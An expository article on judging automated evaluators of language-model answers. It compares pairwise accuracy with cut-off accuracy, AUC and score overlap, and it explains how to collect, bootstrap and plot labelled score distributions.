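# Judging an automated evaluator by how far its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap

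## What automated evaluators produce and how their accuracy is usually measured

An automated evaluator is a system that scores a language model's answers. Developers use evaluators because their models produce far more answers than people could read, and because for many tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bug in a large program, there is no simple way to check whether the result is good. The model that produces the answers is usually called the generator. The evaluator takes in a question and one of the generator's answers and returns a number. That number may then determine which answer a user sees, which answers enter a training set, or which behaviors a model learns.

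The usual measure of an automated evaluator's accuracy is the percentage of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. That percentage can be high even when the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap so heavily that no cut-off separates the two groups. Detecting the overlap and working out its effects requires looking at the scores themselves, and therefore at how evaluators produce them.

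### How an evaluator makes a score

Most evaluators are reward models, verifiers or judges. A reward model is a language model retrained to output a single quality score instead of text. Each training example is a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. The link between labels and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability that answer $y_1$ to prompt $x$ beats answer $y_2$ as the first fraction below. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by its numerator gives the second.

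$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score, and training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. A gap of 0 between two scores gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

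The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes such a model as recovering the true reward only up to an additive constant. When both answers in each training pair respond to the same prompt, as is common, the constant can differ between prompts, because raising every score for one prompt by 10 doesn't change the training loss. A network that scores all prompts with the same weights probably won't develop offsets that large, but the formula allows them.

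Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick out the good one, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward will do. That is enough for picking a response, but it is little help to someone who wants to accept every answer that scores above 2.0, because the formula gives 2.0 no fixed meaning. The scale also varies arbitrarily between models. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two well-known reward models the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and the correct reply "Novak Djokovic". One scored the reply −1.3 and the other 0.084.

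A verifier has a narrower target, namely whether the answer is correct. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) gives a simple recipe. Show a language model a problem and a proposed solution, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and train it on labelled examples to reply with the right word. At scoring time, ignore the word and read off the probability that the model assigned to "Yes". Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, apply the idea to software agents. Their verifier reads the full record of an agent's attempt at a coding task, and its training labels come from running tests on the agent's code. From the log-probabilities $l_y$ of YES and $l_n$ of NO they compute

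$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the model puts probability 0.6 on YES, 0.2 on NO and the rest on other words, the score is 0.75. This looks like a probability of being correct, but whether three quarters of the answers with that score really are correct is an empirical matter (the name for that agreement is calibration). The vocabulary in this field is loose: Shum and colleagues use "reward model" and "verifier" interchangeably.

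Finally, a judge is an ordinary language model with instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the model must rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out its reasoning, and end with an integer. This method needs no training, but the scale is coarse. Malik and colleagues had judges rate four candidate answers one at a time on a ten-point scale and found that the judges tended to give several of them the same grade. Many developers therefore show the judge two answers at once and have it pick the better one. This comparison produces no separate score for either answer, so there is no score distribution to examine.

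### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy at a cut-off

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one better and one worse answer, in which the evaluator gives the better answer the higher score. *RewardBench*, a leaderboard for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this measure, counting a win whenever a model's reward for the chosen answer exceeds its reward for the rejected one. The measure also works for integer grades given to single answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares such grades to derive preferences, then counts how often those preferences match the reference.

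Cut-off accuracy starts from single answers. Fix a number, call every answer that scores above it "correct" and every other answer "incorrect", and count how often the classification is right. Suppose an evaluator has graded one correct and one incorrect answer to each of four questions:

| Question | Score of the correct answer | Score of the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
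| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

The correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one in every row, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. When the answers are judged individually, a cut-off of 5.5 misclassifies the incorrect answer with a 7 and the correct answer with a 3. It classifies the other six of the eight answers correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, and no other cut-off does better. Pairwise accuracy measures whether the scores put two answers to the same question in the right order, while cut-off accuracy measures how well a score by itself indicates whether an answer is correct, whichever question it belongs to.

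The eight answers fall into four cells:

| | Score above 5.5 | Score of 5.5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3 true positives (9, 8, 6) | 1 false negative (3) |
| Incorrect answers | 1 false positive (7) | 3 true negatives (5, 4, 2) |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that score above the cut-off, here 3 out of 4. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that score above it, here 1 out of 4. Measuring the two rates separately helps because cut-off accuracy can be high even for an evaluator that cannot rank answers. If a generator gets 90% of its answers right, an evaluator that gives every answer the same passing score has a cut-off accuracy of 90%. Its TPR and FPR are both 1, which shows that it passes every incorrect answer as well as every correct one.

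A lower cut-off accepts at least as many correct and incorrect answers, so neither rate can fall. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is called the AUC. If the scores carry no information about correctness, the curve follows the diagonal and the AUC is 0.5. If some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, the curve passes through the top left corner, where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0, and the AUC is 1.

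The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example, comparing each of the four correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, regardless of question, gives 16 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Pairwise accuracy is 100% on the same eight scores because it compares only answers to the same question.

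Shum and colleagues compute the AUC over 16,000 attempts by a coding agent, 32 at each of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified test set. With the training mix that worked best overall, their verifier had an AUC of 0.805 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.755 on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The AUC therefore depends on the set of answers being scored as well as on the evaluator.

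Some evaluations do not provide enough data to draw a curve. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 judges are given the record of an agent's session at a computer, and each returns a verdict of SUCCESS or FAIL. Such a verdict already has a cut-off applied, so each judge supplies only one point, a single TPR with a single FPR. The labels also limit which measures can be computed. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 pairs with a human preference, which are enough for pairwise accuracy but not for a cut-off, since a preferred answer may still be wrong. It also provides 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each and a correctness label on every answer, which are enough to compute all of the measures above.

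### The word "separability"

From here on, separability means how far apart the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers lie under one evaluator. In work on benchmarks, the word instead refers to whether a test can tell two generators apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) defines it as the percentage of model pairs whose benchmark scores have confidence intervals that do not overlap, and *EffiEval* (2025) uses the same definition.

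A judge can rank generators well but separate correct from incorrect answers poorly, because averaging hides the overlap between individual grades. Suppose a judge's grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, and two generators' average grades differ by half a point. With 500 answers each, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.18 points either side of each mean, so they don't overlap. If correct and incorrect answers also differed by only half a point on average, with the same spread, their grades would overlap almost entirely.

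### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a score is to accept or reject a single answer, for instance when a developer filters training examples or decides whether to show a result to a user. The decision depends directly on a cut-off score.

Another use is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and the result depends only on which answer to that question scores highest.

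The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each of many prompts, the generator writes several answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, which weights each answer by its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. All the scores in the group affect training, including those of mediocre answers that best-of-N would discard. If the evaluator regularly overrates some kind of wrong answer, the generator will learn to produce it.

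### The reported figures

Published accuracies are high. Viswanathan and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the top models reach 94% on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. They reject the view that reward modelling is "nearly solved", though they say benchmarks make it look that way. If anything, their figures are low. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported 96.4% on RewardBench and 84.1% on RewardBench 2 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 97.8% and 86.5% respectively for an experimental version. In February 2026, Jia and colleagues reached 90.7% on RewardBench 2 with a judge that writes criteria tailored to the two answers and then compares them. A variant that graded each answer separately got 86.1%. Among reward models that output only a score, 84.1% was still the highest result in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026).

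A pairwise accuracy of 94% is reassuring because guessing gets only 50%, and 94% is close to the maximum. The 84% on RewardBench 2 is measured differently. As Malik and colleagues explain, the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%, and the final score is a plain average over six domains, one of which (Ties, for questions with several right answers) has its own scoring rule. An evaluator that picks correctly on 84% of four-way questions wins between 84% and 95% of the underlying pairs, since each failure loses at least one of three pairs and at most all three. Some of the apparent drop from 94% to 84% may therefore come from the format alone.

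The average also combines scores that vary widely by category. The model with 84.1% overall scores 98.4% at telling responsive answers from off-topic ones, 77.6% in mathematics, and 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Liu and colleagues are wary of the older benchmark, RewardBench, even though their own models lead on it. Across 31 open reward models, they found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently bring gains on seven newer benchmarks.

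Except on the Ties questions, both benchmarks count only how often a correct answer scores higher than the incorrect ones it is compared with, regardless of where the scores fall on the scale. A model can therefore rank 94% of its pairs correctly even when its scores for correct and incorrect answers cover much the same range.

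## Why a high pairwise accuracy can go with overlapping scores

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reward model had perfect pairwise accuracy, although its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily on the same pairs. The test pairs came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled several answers, scored them with the reward model, and paired a random correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. The incorrect answer scored higher in a fair number of pairs, so they kept only pairs in which the correct answer led by at least 2 points. This filter guaranteed 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

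Some of that overlap may come from differences between problems, since a reward model can score all the answers to one problem higher than all the answers to another. But scores can also overlap despite high pairwise accuracy when all problems share one scale, because choosing between two answers is easier than judging one on its own.

### Choosing between two answers and judging one

Psychologists worked out the relation between these two tasks while studying perception. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes a "yes-no" experiment in which an observer looks at a grey screen and reports whether it contains a faint image of a face. In a "two-alternative forced choice" experiment, the observer sees two screens, exactly one of which contains the face, and has to say which. Signal detection theory assumes that each screen gives the observer a single number, the strength of the evidence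 for a face, which varies randomly from trial to trial. An observer answering yes or no needs a criterion, a number above which to say yes, whereas an observer choosing between two screens can pick the one with the larger number.

An automated evaluator's score corresponds to the strength of evidence, and a cut-off corresponds to the criterion. Needing a criterion causes practical problems. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model either compared two exchanges or rated each one from 0 to 10. The comparison prompt needed no scale, but the rating prompt had to define one so that ratings from separate calls would be comparable. The rating prompt also had to discourage middling ratings, which otherwise clustered between 5 and 7.

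Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit Green (1964) with the theorem that the area under the ROC curve from a yes-no experiment equals the share of correct choices an unbiased observer would make in a forced-choice experiment. For evaluators, this means that the AUC equals pairwise accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, as described in the previous section.

In the example, the scores of the correct answers (9, 8, 6 and 3) overlap with those of the incorrect ones (7, 5, 4 and 2), but the correct answers still score higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, a pairwise accuracy of 0.75.

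Lowering the cut-off gradually from the top of the scale traces the ROC curve. Each time the cut-off passes a correct answer, the TPR rises by 1/4, which adds a horizontal strip of height 1/4 to the area under the curve. The strip runs from the current FPR to the right-hand edge of the plot, so its width is 1 − FPR, the share of incorrect answers that score below this correct answer. The four strips have widths of 4/4, 4/4, 3/4 and 1/4, so their total area is again 0.75. Landy's sketch of the general proof uses the same strips, made infinitely thin.

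Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain the theorem to radiologists, who usually rate one scan at a time. They note that computing the area from such ratings amounts to pairing the scans at random afterwards and checking which scan in each pair was rated more suspicious. They also stress that the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the two distributions, since only the order of the ratings matters.

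Pairwise accuracy equals the AUC only if the pairs are drawn from the whole set of answers. Benchmarks mostly pair answers to the same question, so pairwise accuracy can exceed the AUC, as in the example (100% against 0.75). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports both measures. It computes accuracy from five pairs per question, and the AUC after rescaling the scores within each question to a common range.

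### The formulas for normal scores

The shape of the distributions determines how much harder it is to judge one answer. In the standard case, the scores of correct answers and those of incorrect answers are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Let $d$ (d-prime) be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

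Pairwise accuracy is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's score has mean $d$. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The probability that this difference is positive, and so the pairwise accuracy, is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

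For a cut-off, it is convenient to put the two means at $d/2$ and $-d/2$, as *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) does in a model of how people recognize items they have seen before. With a cut-off at $c$, the two rates are

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(d/2 - c), \qquad \text{FPR} = \Phi(-d/2 - c).$$

If half of the answers are correct, the best cut-off is the midpoint, $c = 0$, where the two curves cross, because correct answers are more common than incorrect ones at every score above it and less common at every score below it. The TPR is then $\Phi(d/2)$ and the FPR is $1 - \Phi(d/2)$, so the evaluator classifies a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of each group correctly.

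The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves, following the definition in Pastore and Calcagni (2019). Below the midpoint, the lower curve is that of the correct answers, and the area under it there is $\Phi(-d/2)$. Above the midpoint, the lower curve is that of the incorrect answers, with the same area. Together:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best cut-off accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

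A comparison has the whole distance $d$ to work with, at the price of noise from two scores instead of one, which raises the standard deviation only to 1.41. A cut-off has to sit somewhere between the two means, so each group is only $d/2$ away from it. The comparison comes out ahead by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Solving the first formula for $d$ and putting the result into the other two gives this table:

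| Pairwise accuracy | d-prime | Best cut-off accuracy (half of answers correct) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 82% | 36% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 88% | 24% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 95% | 10% |

If an evaluator in the 90% row scores 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the best cut-off lies 0.91 standard deviations from each mean. It rejects 18 of the correct answers and accepts 18 of the incorrect ones, so 18% of the answers that pass are wrong. The evaluator misorders only 10% of pairs but misjudges 18% of single answers. The ratio gets worse further down the table. At a pairwise accuracy of 99%, the evaluator misorders 1% of pairs and misjudges 5% of single answers.

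The extra errors come from pairs in which both answers fall on the same side of the cut-off. With a pairwise accuracy of 90%, the two answers fall on their correct sides in about 67% of random pairs and both fall on the wrong side in another 3%. In the remaining 30% they fall on the same side, so the cut-off misjudges one of them. But the correct answer still has the higher score in 23 of those 30, and these count as successes in pairwise accuracy (67 + 23 = 90).

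Hanley and McNeil's paper includes real ratings that come close to this row. One reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

The AUC is 0.893. For that AUC, the formulas predict a best cut-off accuracy of 81% and an overlap of 38%. The best actual cut-off counts ratings of 4 and 5 as abnormal. It catches 86% of the abnormal scans and wrongly flags 22% of the normal ones, so its accuracy is 82% if the two kinds of scan are equally common. The actual overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two groups' shares at each rating, is 36%.

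The same conversion applies to published figures. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that write comments on scientific papers, assuming that weaker papers should draw more comments. They compared papers that had done well by measures such as citations and review scores with papers that had done badly. The best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, which they identify as an AUC. If comment counts were roughly normal with equal spread, using the count to classify single papers as strong or weak would give the right answer about 75% of the time.

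### What the sign of a difference leaves out

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs for which the difference between the evaluator's two scores has the same sign as the difference in true quality. A difference of 0.01 in the right direction therefore counts as much as a difference of 10, even though a cut-off would separate the first pair only if it fell within that 0.01 gap.

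Two evaluators with the same accuracy can thus differ greatly in their margins. Suppose each scores ten pairs and gets nine right, for a pairwise accuracy of 90%. Evaluator A scores the correct answer 10 points higher than the incorrect one in each of the nine pairs it gets right, and 0.01 points lower in the pair it gets wrong. Evaluator B scores the correct answer 0.01 points higher in its nine pairs and 10 points lower in the remaining one. On average, A scores correct answers about 9 points higher than incorrect ones, while B scores them about 1 point lower.

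Even perfect pairwise accuracy constrains the scores very little. Viswanathan and colleagues consider answers whose quality comes in whole-number levels, and a reward model that spaces the levels evenly but adds some error to each score. As long as every error is smaller than half the spacing, the model never misorders two answers of different quality. But if the errors are spread evenly over that range, the scores of two equally good answers will differ by more than half the spacing a quarter of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model can have no pairwise error while its squared error, the usual measure of distance from the true scores, takes any value.

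That paper still prefers the pairwise measure for selecting an answer, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the selection. It also questions whether a true numerical reward exists if all anyone can observe is which of two answers people prefer. Both points are fair reasons to ignore the units of the score, but not to ignore the margins when a later step uses them, as reinforcement learning does.

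The margins also indicate which verdicts to trust, which overall accuracy can't show. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real users' conversations with chatbots. Its accuracy rose to 87% on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the total, and kept rising with higher thresholds. After the researchers fitted a curve that converts margins into probabilities, the predicted chance of a right verdict differed from the observed accuracy by less than 3% on average.

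The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a major benchmark, scores margins as well as ordering. Each question in the subset has several correct answers. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. An evaluator whose scores vary more among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones loses credit, even if its ordering is perfect.

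### Ties

Researchers count pairs with equal scores in different ways, and the choice affects the accuracy. The CT ratings give 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the lower rating in 161, and the other 310 pairs are tied. Dropping the ties gives an accuracy of 94%, counting each tie as half a success gives 89%, and counting ties as errors gives 84%. Only the 89% equals the AUC. Counting a tie as half a success also matches the average result of breaking it with a coin flip, so an evaluator with no information gets 50%, however often it ties.

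Reward models with continuous scores rarely give two answers the same score, but judges that give whole-number grades often do. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared automatic evaluators of machine translation on three language pairs. Two evaluators trained to predict a continuous quality score each gave tied scores to at most 1.3% of pairs, while prompting GPT-4 for a score produced ties on 47% to 70%. With rates like these, the rule for ties can decide which evaluator ranks highest.

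Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give figures for language-model judges on RewardBench, counting ties as half. Grading answers one at a time from 1 to 9, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 84.0% and tied on 17% of pairs. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 72.2% and tied on 35%. Rough arithmetic shows what the other rules would have given:

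| Judge | Ties dropped | Ties as half | Ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 91% | 84% | about 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 84% | 72% | about 55% |

A paper that dropped ties could report 84% for the small model, the same figure that a paper counting each tie as half would report for GPT-4o.

Many of these ties come from rounding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible grade before it outputs one, and Wang and colleagues also computed the average grade weighted by those probabilities. Using this average as the score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Among the pairs that had been tied, the right answer had the higher average about 70% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

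Dropping ties also makes results open to manipulation. Deutsch and colleagues sorted a continuous evaluator's scores into a few equal-width buckets. Translations of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank, often landed in the same bucket. When all the translations of a sentence tied, the correlation statistic in use at the time was undefined, and the sentence was left out of the average. The evaluator's measured performance rose by a wide margin, although the only change was that its scores were coarser. The Workshop on Machine Translation, which runs a regular contest for such evaluators, has changed how it handles ties several times. Its statistics in effect treated an evaluator's ties as errors from 2010 to 2012, dropped them in 2013, gave them half credit from 2014 to 2016, and treated them as errors again from 2017 to 2020.

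Deutsch and colleagues argue that an evaluator should get credit for giving two translations the same score when human raters also consider them equal, as they did for 53% of the English-German pairs. That makes sense for graded quality, but a tie is always wrong when each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. If ties get half credit in that case and the tie rate is reported, readers can work out the accuracy under other ways of counting ties.

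When a judge sees both answers at once, its verdict may depend on which comes first, so researchers often run each pair in both orders and average the accuracy. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a pair on which the judge changes its verdict always contributes exactly 50%. Such a pair is effectively a tie, but the average hides it. An accuracy of 80% could therefore come from a judge that is consistently right on 80% of pairs and consistently wrong on the rest, or from one that is consistently right on 60% and swayed by the order on the other 40%.

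### Scores that are not normal

The table assumes normal distributions of equal spread, but its formulas also hold in other cases. Macmillan and Creelman imagine the two curves drawn on a sheet of rubber. Stretching the sheet sideways, more in some places than in others, changes the shape of both curves but leaves the TPR and FPR at every cut-off the same. The formulas therefore hold whenever *some* stretching of the scale would make both distributions normal with equal spread. They may still apply to a verifier whose probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1.

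Unequal spread is common in experiments on human perception and memory, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model that allows for it. Unequal spread can change the table only slightly. If one group's scores have twice the standard deviation of the other's, a pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to a best cut-off accuracy of 84% instead of 82%.

Other distribution shapes change the result more. Suppose each group's scores are spread evenly over a range of the same width, so both distributions are rectangles, and the range for correct answers starts higher. An incorrect answer can outscore a correct one only if both scores fall where the ranges overlap. If the shared part is a fraction $v$ of each range, both scores fall in it with probability $v^2$, and the incorrect answer scores higher half of those times. A pairwise accuracy of 90% requires $v^2/2 = 0.1$, so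 $v$ is 0.45. The overlap is then 45% and the best cut-off accuracy is 78%, both worse than with normal distributions.

Accuracy with a cut-off can also be higher than pairwise accuracy. An evaluator might give one in ten incorrect answers a higher score than any correct answer, and the rest lower scores than any correct answer. Its pairwise accuracy would be 90%. A cut-off just below the lowest score for a correct answer would accept every correct answer and reject 90% of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 95% if half the answers are correct.

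These two cases are the extremes. Let $J$ be the largest difference between TPR and FPR at any cut-off, so that the best cut-off accuracy with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers is $(1+J)/2$. The ROC curve never rises above the line TPR = FPR + $J$, which limits the area under it to $1-(1-J)^2/2$, the value for the rectangles. And since the curve never falls as it moves right, the area is at least TPR × (1 − FPR) at the best cut-off, which is never less than $J$. Writing $A$ for the AUC, these limits give

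$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2}} \;\le\; \text{best cut-off accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

An AUC of 90% allows anything from 78% to 95%, and an AUC of 99% allows anything from 93% to 99.5%. The width of the first range supports Adams (1999), who called the Wilcoxon statistic, another name for the AUC, "too loosely defined" as a measure of separability for classification rules. Hanley and McNeil found that human ratings in perception and medical imaging fit the normal model reasonably well, but warned that scores computed by a formula might not. Automated evaluators compute their scores, so the table is best used as a first estimate until the actual distributions are available.

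Pairwise accuracy is still a suitable measure when the task is to choose between two answers. If a program has one correct and one incorrect draft and must show a user one of them, an evaluator with a pairwise accuracy of 90% will pick the correct draft nine times out of ten, however much the distributions overlap. This holds only if the test pairs were about as hard to tell apart as the program's drafts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends evaluators that compare answers directly for reranking a few candidates or breaking hard ties. For filtering large datasets, it usually prefers evaluators that score each answer separately, which need a scale that stays stable across prompts and levels of difficulty.

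## Collect labelled scores and plot the two distributions

Replacing the previous section's estimates with real distributions takes a table with one row per answer. The steps are:

1. Choose questions like those the evaluator will face, and draw several answers to each from the generator whose answers it will score in practice.
2. Label every answer correct or incorrect, without looking at its score.
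3. Have the evaluator score each answer on its own.
4. Record which question each answer belongs to, next to its label and score.
5. Plot the scores of the correct answers and those of the incorrect answers on the same axis.

The generator should run with its normal settings, including the sampling temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this changes the model's behavior.

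Scoring answers one at a time matters because a judge that sees two candidates together may score each relative to the other. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a system that scores pairs of candidate actions for an agent working in a computer terminal, and cautions that the scores are comparative ratings, not probabilities of success. A mediocre answer might get an 8 next to a bad one and a 5 next to a good one, so neither score would belong in a plot of scores for single answers.

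### How many questions and answers

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses a small labelled pilot to decide how to allocate computing power to repeated attempts, typically with 8 to 64 answers per question. When a question has several answers, usually some are correct and others incorrect, so the question contributes scores to both distributions. If a generator solves a question 80% of the time, four answers will all be correct in 41% of cases, eight answers in 17%, and sixteen in 3%.

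Past that point, adding questions helps more than adding answers per question. Miller considers a case where each answer counts as 0 or 1 and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of the average result is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ times what it would be with one answer. Going from 8 answers per question to 16 therefore lowers the variance by 10%, while doubling the number of questions halves it.

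Answers to the same question tend to get similar scores, so a long list of scores can contain much less information than its length suggests. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an average grows when each question has $n$ answers whose scores have correlation $\rho$. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as $1 + \rho(n-1)$. *UniScale* (2026) plots 105,840 verifier scores, but they come from only 210 questions, with 504 answers each. If the correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be about 102, and the full set would contain about as much information as 1,040 independent scores.

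*GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. *Position* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. A reasonable target is therefore a few hundred questions with 8 to 16 answers each. A very accurate generator requires more data, because the small number of incorrect answers limits the precision. If 95% of answers are correct, 400 questions with 8 answers each yield only 160 incorrect answers.

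### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is a convenient way to get a confidence interval for the AUC or the overlap. It samples from the original dataset with replacement to make a new one of the same size, then recomputes the statistic. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must take a whole question with all of its answers, because drawing single answers would treat answers to the same question as independent.

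Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, compared bootstrap intervals made by drawing single samples with those made by drawing whole animals. They simulated a blood test on 100 animals with six samples each. When the animals differed substantially, 95% intervals made by drawing single samples contained the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. Drawing whole animals raised this to about 94%, with intervals up to 2.5 times as wide. Both methods worked when the animals barely differed.

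The correction can be small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares four language models' research proposals, drawing whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the models' ranking. In Pang and colleagues' data from 72 pigs, the two methods gave nearly the same interval. But it is hard to know in advance how much the questions differ, and drawing whole questions takes little extra work. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for it.

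### Histograms, density plots and cumulative curves

A histogram is the simplest plot. Both groups need the same bins, and each bar should show the fraction of its group that falls in that bin. If the bars showed raw counts and the generator were right 90% of the time, the incorrect answers would be barely visible.

The histogram's bin width affects the apparent overlap. Suppose the scores of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers are drawn at random from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the true overlap is 100%. With 20 bins, chance differences between the bars reduce the measured overlap to about 65% on average. With 1,000 bins, most scores are the only one in their bin, and the measured overlap is about 5%. With a single bin, the measured overlap is 100% even if the evaluator separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly.

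A kernel density plot replaces each score with a small bump, usually a normal curve, and adds up the bumps. The standard deviation of each bump is the bandwidth, which has much the same effect as bin width. *Arrow plot*, a paper on comparing gene activity between groups, gives a standard choice for $n$ scores with standard deviation $s$:

$$h = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{1/5} s\, n^{-1/5} \approx 1.06\, s\, n^{-1/5}$$

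It adds that this bandwidth may smooth too much if the scores have several peaks. Pastore and Calcagni also note in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* that an overlap computed from such curves depends on the kernel and the bandwidth.

Verifier scores are hard to smooth because they often cluster near 0 or 1. In *UniScale*, correct answers score 0.88 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and most score close to 1. For 1,000 such scores, the formula gives a bandwidth of about 0.05. If this verifier gave many correct answers a score of 0.99 and many incorrect ones 0.93, a bandwidth of 0.05 would turn the two groups into bumps that share 55% of their area, even though the groups have no scores in common. At a bandwidth of 0.01, the bumps would share less than 1%. The wider bumps would also extend past 1, the maximum score.

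One remedy is to plot the log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, instead of the probability $r$. This moves 0.93 to 2.6 and 0.99 to 4.6, and removes the boundaries at 0 and 1. For a verifier that computes its score from the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", the log-odds are the difference between the two. Those log-probabilities are worth saving, because a score rounded to exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.

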